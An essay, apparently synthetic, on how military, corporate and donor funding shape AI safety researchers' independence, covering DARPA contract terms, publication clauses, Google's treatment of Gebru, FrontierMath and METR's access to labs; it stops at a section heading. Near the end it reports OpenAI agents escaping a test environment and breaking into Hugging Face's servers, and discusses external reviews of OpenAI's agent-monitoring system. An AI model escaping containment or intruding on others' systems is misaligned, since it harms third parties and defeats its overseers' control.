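# Defense, Corporate and Philanthropic Funding as Threats to the Independence of AI Safety Researchers

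## Who pays for AI safety research, and what independence means

AI safety research is work on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm. It covers alignment (getting a system to pursue what people intend), robustness (keeping it reliable under attack or in unfamiliar conditions) and evaluation (measuring what it can do and how it fails). Much of the money for it comes from military and intelligence agencies, the technology companies that build the systems, and a small number of very rich donors. All of these funders care what the research finds, which raises the question of whose money reduces a researcher's independence the most.

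In December 2020, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru told VentureBeat, in the outlet's paraphrase, that AI research needs better options than corporate and military funding. She had just lost her job as co-lead of Google's ethical AI team. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that Google forced her out after a long disagreement over the release of a paper on the risks of large language models, a line of research at the core of the company's business. TIME notes that Google says she resigned.

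Gebru works in AI ethics, which deals with fairness, accountability and the social effects of AI. The field overlaps with safety research but has its own venues and funders. Her remark was about AI research in general, but the complaint applies to safety research too, and she has repeated it. When she set up her institute, BloombergQuint's *Timnit Gebru’s New Research Group Wants to Free AI* quoted her on the two goals behind AI funding: making a large corporation as much money as possible, and "how do we kill more people more efficiently". In 2026 she said in Scientific American's *Timnit Gebru* that incentives in science should be "decoupled from corporations or the military".

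Gebru turned to philanthropy to fund the Distributed AI Research Institute, which began with $3.7 million from backers including the Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller foundations, according to Tech Brew (2021). In an op-ed quoted in the same article, she still objected that the technology leaders who push out people like her also "control big philanthropy". She added that antagonizing a potential funder would put her colleagues' jobs at risk as well as her own.

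### Where the money comes from

Funders support research in several ways. A contract obliges the researcher to deliver something specific by a set date. A grant funds a project the researcher has proposed and usually requires reports along the way. A gift comes with few or no formal obligations. In-kind support is anything useful other than money, such as computing time, data or free use of a model.

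Defense agencies tend to fund research through contracts. In a typical example, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announces a topic, invites proposals and negotiates each award. Federal procurement rules govern the pricing of any resulting contract. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) describes a newer program for university teams that is the closest match to what civilian safety researchers do. It covers interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does), control (keeping a model within the limits its operators set) and adversarial robustness. DARPA runs the program with the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US civilian funder of basic science, and nearly 130 universities responded to the first call for information. Awards in the current cycle are about $1.5 million over one year,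 according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from the charitable grants platform Manifund.

There is no reliable total for defense spending on AI safety. Granted AI, a grant-search company, puts DARPA's spending on all AI research at $314 million in fiscal year 2025. That figure deserves some caution because it comes from a vendor's blog. If it is right, DARPA spent no more than that on AI safety that year, but the armed services and intelligence agencies have their own research budgets.

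Companies pay in the widest variety of ways. They employ safety researchers, make grants and gifts to universities and nonprofits, and hand out computing time and model access. No reliable total exists here either, partly because a company's safety payroll does not appear on any list of grants. What outsiders can see is a handful of announcements of very different sizes, which Manifund collects:

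- In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA committed computing time with a stated value of $250 million, over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Spread evenly, that is $50 million a year, none of it cash.
- In September 2026 Mercor, which supplies human experts to AI developers, put up $5 million for safety research.
- The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, established a safety fund of a little over $10 million in 2023. It has announced no new grantees in 2026 and appears to be winding the fund down.

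Philanthropic funding is much easier to count. The biggest donor organization is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. Manifund calculated a total of $409 million for 2025 from the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds. The two 2025 figures differ mostly because they count different things.

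The funding listed in Manifund's table adds up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals are imprecise because many entries are best guesses, some money is counted twice when one funder gives through another, and at least one fund's 2026 figure includes causes other than AI. Their order of magnitude is probably right, though, if the 2026 plans hold. The 2026 total also includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its funding falls somewhere between philanthropic and corporate.

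These sums can transform a single organization. The safety nonprofit FAR.AI received funding commitments of more than $30 million in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the group's main supporters.

Civilian government money is the fourth source. It is a natural point of comparison for the others because a science agency has no AI product to sell and no weapons to field. The amounts are small. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a grant program whose total support had reached £27 million when AISI announced the first 60 recipients. In the United States, the main civilian body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The think tank IFP puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and thinks it needs $84 million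 a year.

Mixed funding also complicates the comparison. The British program pools public money with contributions from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences, so its grantees receive some corporate and philanthropic money. In the United States, NSF presents AI Forge as a joint program for national security. A civilian agency and a military one both back the project of a professor with an AI Forge award.

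Most of the money that anyone can count is philanthropic, but that may reflect what funders publish more than who pays most. One large developer's safety payroll could rival a major foundation's grants and would not appear in these figures.

### The parts of independence

Independence is a researcher's freedom to choose questions and methods, reach any conclusion, publish it and speak about it without a funder penalizing them. A researcher can lose one of these freedoms and keep the rest.

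AI Forge raises the issue of who chooses the research question. DARPA publishes a list of challenges, and university teams propose ways of meeting them. One challenge is to trace why an AI system failed after a long series of interactions, without access to the model's internals. A team that takes this on can pick its own techniques and report that none of them work, but it cannot spend the award on an unrelated question, such as how chatbots affect teenagers.

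Researchers can lose independence in their choice of methods even when they can choose their questions and publish their findings freely. Suppose a company lets an outside group query its model for free but gives it no access to the internals. The group can investigate whether the model deceives its users, conclude that it does, and say so publicly, but it can't check that conclusion with the methods that might settle it.

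The crudest pressure is to change the conclusion. For example, a client might accept an evaluator's tests and publication date but want "unsafe" changed to "needs further study" while the evaluator's funding for next year is at stake.

Gebru's own case is an example of pressure on publication. According to TIME, she refused a demand to remove her name from the paper. She lost her job, and the paper was published. Had she agreed, the question, method and argument would have stayed the same, and she would have lost only the right to publish the work as hers.

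Funding can also depend on what a researcher says in public. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation to the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Manifund quotes the fund as citing public statements of his that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The quoted passage does not criticize his research. A funder may have good reasons for such a decision, but the researcher still loses support because of his speech.

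The words "without loss" matter to the definition because Gebru did publish, but she could not do so and keep her position. Still, the definition should not count every rejected application as an attack on independence. A researcher who never had a funder's money loses nothing when the funder prefers another proposal, but one with six staff whose renewal fails after a critical paper clearly does. Some cases fall in between, such as a researcher who had good reason to expect a grant and had planned around it, and it seems better to treat these as a matter of degree than to draw a line.

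### Result bias and agenda bias

Funders can cause result bias by affecting what a study finds or concludes. They can also cause agenda bias by affecting which questions researchers study, even when every study is sound.

Rediet Abebe, a computer scientist and co-founder of Black in AI, said at the 2020 NeurIPS machine learning conference that she would refuse Google's money. According to VentureBeat, she said one person might manage to keep the funding separate from the work, but she expected "a communal shift" towards work that suits the funder when many researchers depend on it.

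Her point holds even if nobody behaves badly. Suppose a company funds forty teams to study how outsiders trick its model into giving dangerous instructions. All forty do careful work, several embarrass the company, and the company publishes everything. The funding has not biased the results, and a reader who checked every paper line by line would find nothing wrong. But those forty teams are no longer available to study whether the model should have gone on sale, or whether the company's account of its safety testing is accurate.

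The two biases therefore call for different evidence. Researchers can look for result bias by comparing the answers of funded and unfunded studies of the same question. Agenda bias only shows up across a field, and finding it requires an estimate of what the field would have studied with other money, which is much harder to know. Blocking a paper may leave the study itself unchanged, but it skews the set of findings that readers see, so its effect is a form of result bias.

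Agenda bias is also hard to fit into a definition of independence based on what researchers stand to lose, because it works mostly through offers of funding. Nobody punishes researchers for ignoring a call for proposals, and those who answer one may be acting freely, but the field can still drift towards what its funders find interesting. This worry is not new. In an essay that Biometric Update's *Big tech control over AI research* summarizes, Meredith Whittaker compares the influence of large technology companies on academic AI with that of the US military on science during the Cold War.

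### Interests, levers and the cost of refusing

To compare such different funders, we need to ask the same three questions about each. What outcome does the funder want? What lever does it have, meaning a specific way it can change what a researcher does or says, deliberately or not? And how much would the researcher lose by refusing?

"Corporate money" is too coarse a category to distinguish Gebru's position at Google from that of a tenured professor with a modest research gift from the company. Google has the same obvious interest in how people see its language models in both cases. But it employed Gebru and could use her job as leverage, and she lost it when she refused to comply. The professor's salary comes from the university, so a professor who refused would lose perhaps one doctoral student's funding.

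Militaries want reliable systems that they can field, which overlaps with safety more than critics of defense funding tend to acknowledge. Commanders have good reason to want to know about failures before a system is in use, and DARPA argues that private industry neglects such problems because they bring no immediate commercial payoff. One DARPA office lists reducing the risks of misalignment among its aims, alongside trustworthy AI for "warfighters". But the overlap is limited. AI Forge starts from the premise that national security needs systems that can act faster than traditional human oversight allows. The program is not meant to produce studies concluding that nobody should field such systems, even if those studies might be excellent research.

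A company has products to sell and a regulatory position to protect. It, too, has reasons to want to know about dangerous flaws, since they are cheaper to fix before customers or regulators find them, but it has less reason to want them made public. Brown, writing for MIT Sloan, reports Gebru's argument that large companies do the expensive research themselves, which gives them the power to censor or impede work that shows them in a bad light. Commercial interest can also appear in a fund's eligibility rules. Mercor's fund is open to small startups only if they "do not sell AI training data", which would seem to exclude its competitors.

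Donors usually have nothing to sell, but they have views about which risks matter. Coefficient Giving thinks that AI capable of transforming society may arrive within a few years, and it automatically filters out submissions to its call for founders of new safety organizations if they are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. Jaan Tallinn, the original backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, favors restrictions on AI such as speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. These views are defensible and openly stated, but they still determine which proposals look promising, and a few people evaluate many of the proposals. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving, a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Some donors also hold investments in AI companies, which gives them a financial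 interest as well.

None of this shows that any particular piece of research is compromised. Everyone who pays for research wants something from it, including civilian governments, so if that were enough to compromise a researcher, no paid researcher would be independent. A funder may want accurate results, as a military does when it needs to know whether a system will fail. Or a funder may have a strong interest in the results but no leverage over the researcher, who already has the money and doesn't need more.

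A donor who worries about catastrophic risk will tend to fund people who already worried about it, so their agreement afterwards is poor evidence that the money changed their minds. The money can still shape the field by letting those people hire and publish while others leave for different work. Showing that a researcher lost independence requires some reason to think they would have asked, concluded or said something else without the funder.

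A funder that has never blocked a paper or cut off a critic may have no wish to do so, or its grantees may be choosing their words carefully because they can guess what would happen if they didn't. These two cases look the same from the outside, so a clean record doesn't prove that the researchers are independent.

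## Contract terms on deliverables and publication

A funder's motives are hard to establish from outside, but the terms of an award are usually written down. They specify what a researcher must deliver, when the funder may stop paying, and who can delay publication. Defense agencies set the most demanding terms, but they also publish more of their terms than companies or donors do.

### How a DARPA award works

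A DARPA program usually starts with a program manager, an expert whom the agency hires for a few years to run a set of projects. The manager turns an idea into a public call for proposals, known as a solicitation, that sets a technical goal and divides the work into parts. For example, in the solicitation for AI Quantified (AIQ), a program on understanding and guaranteeing what AI models can do, DARPA describes two groups of teams who will work with a government team to test "the program hypothesis".

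NJIT's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, a summary for university researchers, describes two groups in the program. One works on the mathematical foundations, and the other develops evaluation methods and tests the first group's results at scale. The program also funds dedicated testers. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) announced a $3.7 million contract for the software company to build an evaluation framework and test AI for the program.

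Using separate testers protects against result bias, because a team that exaggerates how well its method works has to convince people who did not invent it. CLARA, a 2026 program that combines machine learning with automated reasoning (software that draws conclusions by logical rules), seems to have a similar division. DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) distinguishes ordinary teams from those doing independent verification and validation ("IV&V"). DARPA pays the testers too, so they are independent of the other teams but not of DARPA. They can establish whether a system meets its target, but they are not hired to judge whether the target was worth setting.

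The targets can be very specific. The solicitation for another program, Cypher Forge, has a table of metrics for each focus area, one of them called "Safely Maximize Learning". The same document lists the meetings that teams must attend (DARPA, 2026). The AIQ schedule on HigherGov, a procurement database, includes monthly calls, site visits, meetings of lead researchers six and twelve months after the start, and a final evaluation meeting. A team that finds something more interesting than its assigned problem will have many chances to tell the program manager, but it must still do the original work unless the manager agrees to change the plan.

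DARPA then decides whether to continue. A notice on FedOps, which reposts federal solicitations, divides each CLARA award into a "base" phase for a feasibility study and an "option" phase for a proof of concept, with a combined limit of $2 million. The option allows DARPA to buy the second phase but does not oblige it to. HigherGov's *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2024) has the usual wording for DARPA's short AI projects: "The Government reserves the right to award only Phase 1 or both phases". The choice depends on performance and available money. The first phase of an AIE project lasts three to nine months, so a team could be preparing for the decision almost as soon as it has hired staff.

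Suppose a team discovers in its first phase that its method for detecting deceptive models fails against slightly cleverer deception. The finding is useful, and DARPA might well be grateful for it, but it also gives the agency a reason not to fund the team's second phase. It would be reasonable for any funder to stop paying for a method that doesn't work. The team therefore has a financial reason to describe the failure as a fixable problem, even though independent testers make that harder to get away with.

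A CLARA team has little control over what it delivers or when, but DARPA wants the results to circulate. DARPA's page *CLARA* describes the program as fundamental research, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* notes that participants are supposed to produce open-source software. When an applicant asked about building on a commercial model, DARPA (2026) replied that the focus was on "open IP". Bordeaux, a 36-month DARPA program on AI and cyber security, looks rather different. Its solicitation sets aside the first three months as a "Security Startup Period" before the technical work begins.

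### AICRAFT, a DARPA project with very light terms

In 2026 AE Studio, a Los Angeles company of about 150 people that builds commercial software and does alignment research, recruited for AICRAFT, a much smaller DARPA-funded project. AICRAFT offers six alignment researchers a team of engineers for two weeks each. Researchers apply with a 500-word abstract and, if selected, spend about two hours a week directing the work, while the engineers put in at least 60 hours. Each researcher receives a final report and a $1,000 stipend, or about $250 an hour. AE Studio can recommend the most promising pilots to DARPA for a three-month extension.

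These terms give the funder almost no leverage over researchers. A researcher who quit halfway through would lose a few hundred dollars and some free engineering help. The possible extension is a bigger incentive, but researchers seem unlikely to shape their careers around it.

The contractor, AE Studio, chooses the researchers. Vaiana, who works there, confirmed that the company evaluates the proposals, and said it was especially keen on ideas that "would likely be untested if they don't run through this seedling" (DARPA's word for a small exploratory project). AE Studio's alignment page advertises research for "government and national security" and displays badges from DARPA and the intelligence agency IARPA that mark its work as eligible for contracts. This gives the company some reason to pick pilots that will impress the customer. Outsiders cannot tell whether it did so.

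Potential applicants asked whether the researcher, AE Studio or the government would own the results, what they would have to do before publishing, and whether they would get the code and data or only a report. Vaiana's public comments on the project cover selection and the type of research, but not these questions. The answers matter more than the stipend, because someone who proposes a new training method and gets back a description of how it performed can't do much with it if another party keeps the code.

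Vaiana pointed out that AICRAFT is "category 6.1" research, the Pentagon's budget label for basic science, and compared it to an NSF grant. The Pentagon normally lets researchers publish 6.1 work freely, but AE Studio's own agreement with the researcher could still restrict publication.

The outcome of AICRAFT is still unclear. AE Studio listed it among its active research in a site index from May 2026, and its alignment page gives no results from the six sprints. What appears to be a later program also has government money, six researchers and two-week sprints, which is the best sign that somebody liked the format. AICRAFT did not limit proposals to set questions, but according to Vaiana, proposals for this program must try to answer one of six that AE Studio has chosen.

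AE Studio also helps run a fellowship with the AI Alignment Foundation, a nonprofit it founded. The British AI Security Institute, Anthropic and others have funded the foundation's research. The fellowship pays $12,000 for eight weeks, and AE Studio tells applicants that every team works toward a public post, with a paper "when the research supports it". A short advertisement can therefore address publication, and AICRAFT's applicants were right to ask about it.

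### Gifts, research agreements and consultancies

Company money can come with fewer conditions than the arrangements above. In July 2026 Microsoft gave New York University's Alignment Research Group $25,000, which NYU (2026) describes as an unrestricted gift to support the group's existing work on language models. The gift came with membership of an alliance led by Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find flaws. The group could spend the money on a study that embarrasses Microsoft, and the company's only recourse would be to withhold future gifts.

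In-kind support directs research a bit more, even when the funder is flexible about topics. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety work on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The company suggests topics but calls its list "non-exhaustive on purpose". The credits work only on Tinker, the company's service for training models, so they wouldn't help a researcher who wants to interview staff at AI companies.

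OpenAI's new fellowship for outside researchers is closer to a job. It runs for about five months from September 2026 and provides a monthly stipend, computing support and OpenAI mentors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026). Each fellow should produce something substantial, "such as a paper, benchmark, or dataset". This doesn't require a favorable conclusion, but a fellow who wants to write about OpenAI's failings will be discussing drafts with OpenAI's staff while OpenAI pays their stipend.

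A sponsored research agreement is a contract between the company and the university. It typically includes a plan of work, a budget, scheduled reports and rules about who can use any inventions, and it often lets the sponsor read a manuscript before submission. Universities tend to let the sponsor only delay publication. Stanford's policy on openness in research allows a delay of up to 90 days for the sponsor to comment or for someone to file a patent, provided there is no reason to expect the sponsor to suppress the paper or insist on substantive changes. The professor has less freedom than with a gift, but the university's lawyers can argue with the company on the professor's behalf.

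Consultants usually have no such help. The company pays them directly, commonly owns their work and binds them to confidentiality. A professor could run the same test on the same model under a gift, a research agreement or a consulting contract. The professor can publish at once under the gift and perhaps after a couple of months under the research agreement, but may need the client's permission to publish at all under the consulting contract. The disclosure "funded by a technology company" is not very informative because it could refer to any of the three.

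Charitable money mostly comes as project grants or general support. A researcher with a project grant normally has to ask the funder before doing something quite different. General support pays for an organization's work as a whole, so its staff can change their minds about what to do. In its 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) planned to spend about $40 million in five months on grants ranging from rapid funding for model access to seed money for entire organizations. The first stage required only 300 words, far less paperwork than a DARPA bid. But an organization that exists because of one donor's seed grant may have more to lose from displeasing its funder than a university team with a strict DARPA contract and several other sources of money.

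### Evidence that terms change the research

A narrow contract should lead to narrower work, but the two could also go together because funders give narrow contracts to less inventive people. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) has a good way to separate these explanations. The US Air Force has long given small companies research awards on topics it specifies in detail, such as a replacement for silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need.

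Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the scores produced a ranking with a funding cutoff. Companies just above and just below the cutoff should be very similar, so a later difference between them probably comes from the award. The main sample was 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award.

Winning an open award raised a company's chance of a later military contract outside the small-business program by 11.4 percentage points, or 69% of the average. It also raised the chance of attracting venture capital by 12 points and of obtaining a patent by 8.9 points. Winning an award on a specified topic had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, but it made the company more likely to win another award from the same program, which Howell and colleagues call lock-in.

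Open competitions attracted younger companies, but that doesn't appear to explain the results. The open awards also helped companies that had previously applied for specified topics. When the Air Force wrote a specified topic more loosely, winning it did lead to more patenting. This last finding is the most useful for other kinds of research because it suggests that the amount of detail in the request matters in itself.

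The study is itself awkward on funder independence, because Jason Rathje worked for the Air Force and Sabrina Howell was an unpaid special government employee of the Defense Department in order to do the research. The paper discloses both facts, and the researchers could hardly have obtained the confidential scores without the Air Force's cooperation. But its findings favored an Air Force reform. Critics had interests as well. SBTC (2022), a trade group for small technology businesses, complained that an earlier version did not compare the open awards with the traditional program. The 2024 version makes that comparison, estimating both effects in the same model.

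This evidence may apply only partly to AI safety, because the outcomes are commercial and a safety researcher who finds a serious flaw may never patent anything. But open awards worked partly because companies knew about technologies that the Air Force hadn't thought of. Safety researchers likewise know of failures that a funder wouldn't think to put in a solicitation, so it is reasonable to expect some of the benefit to carry over.

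The lock-in result applies more directly, because a researcher whose best prospect is always another award from the same office has reason to avoid displeasing that office. The study can't show whether either kind of award makes people less candid. An open competition lets the applicant choose the question, but the Air Force still decides whether the answer is worth buying.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, studied academic scientists, who are a closer match. They compared 73 investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes who mostly relied on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research funder. HHMI chose people instead of projects, funded them for five years, and was lenient at the first review. A standard NIH grant was shorter, funded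 specific aims, and was hard to renew if those aims didn't work out.

HHMI scientists were already exceptional when the institute chose them, so the study weighted the prize winners to match them on their earlier records. It estimated that an HHMI appointment led scientists to publish 39% more papers and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than their least-cited paper from before the appointment. The increase in flops is consistent with the scientists taking bigger risks, and makes it less likely that HHMI had just spotted people who were about to do well anyway.

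The weights can only correct for things the study measured, and an HHMI appointment brings money and prestige as well as freedom. Citations are also an imperfect measure of safety research, some of which is valuable because one company reads it and fixes something. Even so, the study is decent evidence that long, flexible support lets good scientists try things they would otherwise avoid. That doesn't mean every safety funder should copy HHMI, since a donor who expects transformative AI within a few years may not want to wait five years to find out which projects failed.

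Both studies are about the kind of work people do under different terms, so they are relevant to agenda bias. Neither covers whether a funder can stop a finding from being published.

### When the Pentagon can hold up a paper

By default, an unclassified defense contract strictly limits what the contractor can release. Under a standard clause in the Pentagon's procurement rules, number 252.204-7000, a contractor "shall not release to anyone outside the Contractor's organization any unclassified information" about the contract unless the contracting officer approves in writing, the information is already public, or the project counts as fundamental research. The contractor must request approval at least ten business days in advance.

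University researchers rely heavily on the third, which covers fundamental research. NSDD-189, a 1985 presidential directive, defines this as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Under the directive, the government must classify such work if it wants to keep it secret, and otherwise not restrict it. A 2010 Pentagon memo applies this policy to basic research anywhere and to applied research on a university campus, with rare exceptions for work likely to reveal how well a military system performs.

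Under the standard clause, the exemption applies only if the project involves no covered defense information and the contracting officer has determined in writing that it is fundamental research. Covered defense information is mostly controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which the government still restricts. A safety team that attacks a publicly available model can probably publish everything, but it may need permission to share results from testing the model inside a real military system, even though those results will be more useful to the people who depend on that system.

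Researchers who agree to limit publication for proprietary or national security reasons also lose the fundamental research exemption from US export rules. They may then need a license before certain foreign students can work on the project. Universities therefore have a practical reason, as well as a principled one, to reject such limits, and many do reject them for work on campus.

Two recent developments make it harder in 2026 to infer publication terms from a single rule. The government has been rewriting its procurement regulations since 2025, so the wording in a particular award may differ from the traditional clause. DARPA also makes some awards, including those in CLARA, as "Other Transactions", which are exempt from most of those regulations and leave the parties to negotiate the publication terms. Knowing that work is DARPA-funded is therefore no more informative about these terms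 than knowing it is company-funded, and a researcher has to read the actual agreement.

Researchers can publish classified findings only if the government declassifies or clears them, and they can go to prison for breaking this rule. Classified research can be honest and very good, but the public cannot check it.

### Google's employees and OpenAI's benchmark

Google's researchers faced a much less formal kind of control. In December 2020 Reuters reported that the company had added a review for papers on "sensitive topics", including face analysis, political affiliation and systems that recommend content. Authors had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff. In one case, a senior manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a paper on recommendation systems, though he added that this didn't mean hiding from the real challenges. According to Reuters,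 they later removed all references to Google's products from the paper.

Gebru's departure had become public earlier that month. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said that her paper had ignored too much relevant work and didn't meet the company's standard for publication. A paper can fail a lab's standard for good reasons, but this explanation is hard to accept at face value because Google had a commercial interest in the subject and the paper later passed peer review at a leading conference. According to the published version, some of its seven authors had to remove their names at their employer's request.

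Both cases involve Google employees, over whom the company had far more power than it has over a professor who receives a research gift. They are strong evidence about the many safety researchers who work inside AI companies, but weak evidence about academics with company grants.

FrontierMath is a better example of what a company can do to outsiders. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, released this AI benchmark of very hard mathematics problems in November 2024. In December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with around 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only after that announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions.

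Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said the contract had prevented the group from revealing this until around the launch of o3, and admitted that "we should have negotiated harder". Several mathematicians who had written problems said they hadn't known about OpenAI's access, and some were unsure they would have taken part if they had. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but that the agreement was verbal.

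Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its word. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but Epoch gave several innocent explanations for the gap with OpenAI's own result, such as a different set of problems and less computing power. The contract did harm even if OpenAI kept its word, because for several weeks readers treated FrontierMath as an independent test without knowing that the company with the best score had paid for it.

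Unlike most contract restrictions on publication, confidentiality about a funder does not remove or change any results. Companies can also control the text itself, for example by keeping a right to redact reports by assessors who work on their premises.

### Do foundations have a veto?

There is no well-known case of a major AI safety donor using a contract to block a paper. Some grant agreements may allow it, but foundations in this field seldom publish their agreements. When a private foundation funds an organization that is not a public charity, US tax law generally requires it to obtain a written promise that the recipient will report on its spending, repay any money not used for the grant's purpose, and keep the money out of election campaigns and lobbying. The recipient can keep this promise and still publish harsh criticism of the donor.

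A donor with no product to protect has less need for a veto over publication. If it dislikes what a grantee publishes, it can decline the next application without giving a reason. This is a serious power, but the donor can use it only after publication, so a researcher willing to lose future funding can still publish the finding.

### Are written restrictions safer?

Defenders of military funding can reasonably argue that it is better for researchers to know the restrictions before they start. A defense restriction is in the contract, so a researcher can read it, ask a lawyer about it and turn the money down. Google's researchers had already taken their jobs and written their papers when they received the instructions.

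The argument works well for an ordinary university project with a written finding that it is fundamental research, because the researcher knows the limits and anyone else can learn them by asking to see the agreement. It works less well for other defense funding. The decision to fund a second phase depends on a program manager's judgment, and a team can't learn from the contract how much bad news that manager will tolerate. Graduate students and subcontractors often work under terms that somebody else accepted. A researcher with no other offers can understand a restriction and still be unable to refuse it.

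FrontierMath also shows that a written restriction can stay hidden from the people who need to know about it. Epoch could see the clause and could have refused it, but the mathematicians and readers could do neither, and the clause existed to keep them from finding out. For the public, a secret written term was worse than a disclosed informal relationship would have been.

Google's informal pressure became public within months because its employees talked to Reuters, and Gebru's paper appeared despite the company's objections. The employees risked their jobs by talking, and Gebru had already lost hers. A researcher with classified evidence that a weapon's AI is unreliable risks prosecution by disclosing it. The secrecy rule is written down and the researcher agreed to it in advance, but outsiders may never learn that the finding exists.

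## Access to models, computing power and confidential information

A researcher who refuses an AI company's money may still need its permission to study its models. The most capable models run on their developers' own computers, sometimes for months before the public can use them. The developer also keeps the training records and employs the people who remember what went wrong during training. An outside researcher who wants to test whether an unreleased model deceives its overseers has to ask the company for access. The company can offer less access than the researcher needs, take so long to provide it that the model is already on sale, or withdraw the offer.

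METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and how they might cause harm, accepts no compensation for assessing risks, according to its *Featured Research*. But Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others have given it access to models and free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for model use. A company can therefore have leverage over METR without paying it.

### How access shapes an investigation

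In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping untrusted AI under control, to analyze what the agents had done. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI limited their analysis to events between July 7 and July 13, when many of the key steps took place. They first had two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones.

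METR and Redwood published 91 pages about that week, but these do not show whether OpenAI's agents had behaved like this in the spring. METR has since argued that outsiders should lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR also wants these outsiders to be able to run the models involved and analyze the training data.

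The investigation also used about $400,000 worth of tokens at OpenAI's expense, according to an evaluators' estimate that a commenter cited on LessWrong under METR and Redwood's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. Another commenter praised the evaluators' work but pointed out that OpenAI could stop providing free tokens or exclude the evaluators from the next investigation. There is no evidence that OpenAI threatened to do so, but evaluators can recognize the risk without a threat, and METR has been unusually open about how that risk affects its own judgment.

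METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating without their developers' knowledge. The companies couldn't veto the final report, but until a company approved the use of its private information, it could withdraw without anyone announcing that it had taken part. METR says it offered this option partly because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. For the same reason, it set a fairly high bar for disputing companies' redactions. METR also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

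METR stands by its conclusions, and many careful researchers would cut a claim they couldn't fully defend. The missing comparisons are a bigger loss, because a regulator or prospective employee may badly want to know which of the four companies is the most careless. This is a mild result bias, and METR took no payment from the companies for the work.

Confidentiality also limits what evaluators say in conversation. METR tells its staff to use only public information when commenting on an AI developer, and to avoid blanket statements, such as saying that a particular lab has nothing close to some capability. The rule makes sense because a listener could infer a secret from an offhand remark. It also means that the outsiders who know most about these companies have to be especially guarded when discussing them.

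Ordinary pre-release testing often comes with tighter control over publication. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts, which class the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and require the company's written approval before an assessor publishes. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential material, and it changed no conclusions at their request. It still warned readers that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on private information.

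### The METR and Redwood exercise at OpenAI

From July 21 to August 11, 2026, METR and Redwood tried a closer arrangement with OpenAI, each sending one researcher for a pilot review of the system the company uses to monitor its own agents. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that "never left the premises".

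OpenAI received a 61-page internal report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, and they couldn't independently disclose what it removed. They had been able to disclose redactions in some earlier evaluations, and they said they expected more transparency in future ones.

A detailed public description of a monitoring system would help anyone trying to evade it, so OpenAI had a good reason to keep much of the report private. That is a weaker reason for hiding the redactions themselves. If a summary marks where a sentence is missing, readers know to be careful with the conclusion next to it. Without the mark, they may assume the summary contains everything the evaluators wanted to say in public. METR's report on the four companies had handled redactions better, because it came with a statement about whether any of them mattered to its conclusions.

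### OpenAI's four agreements

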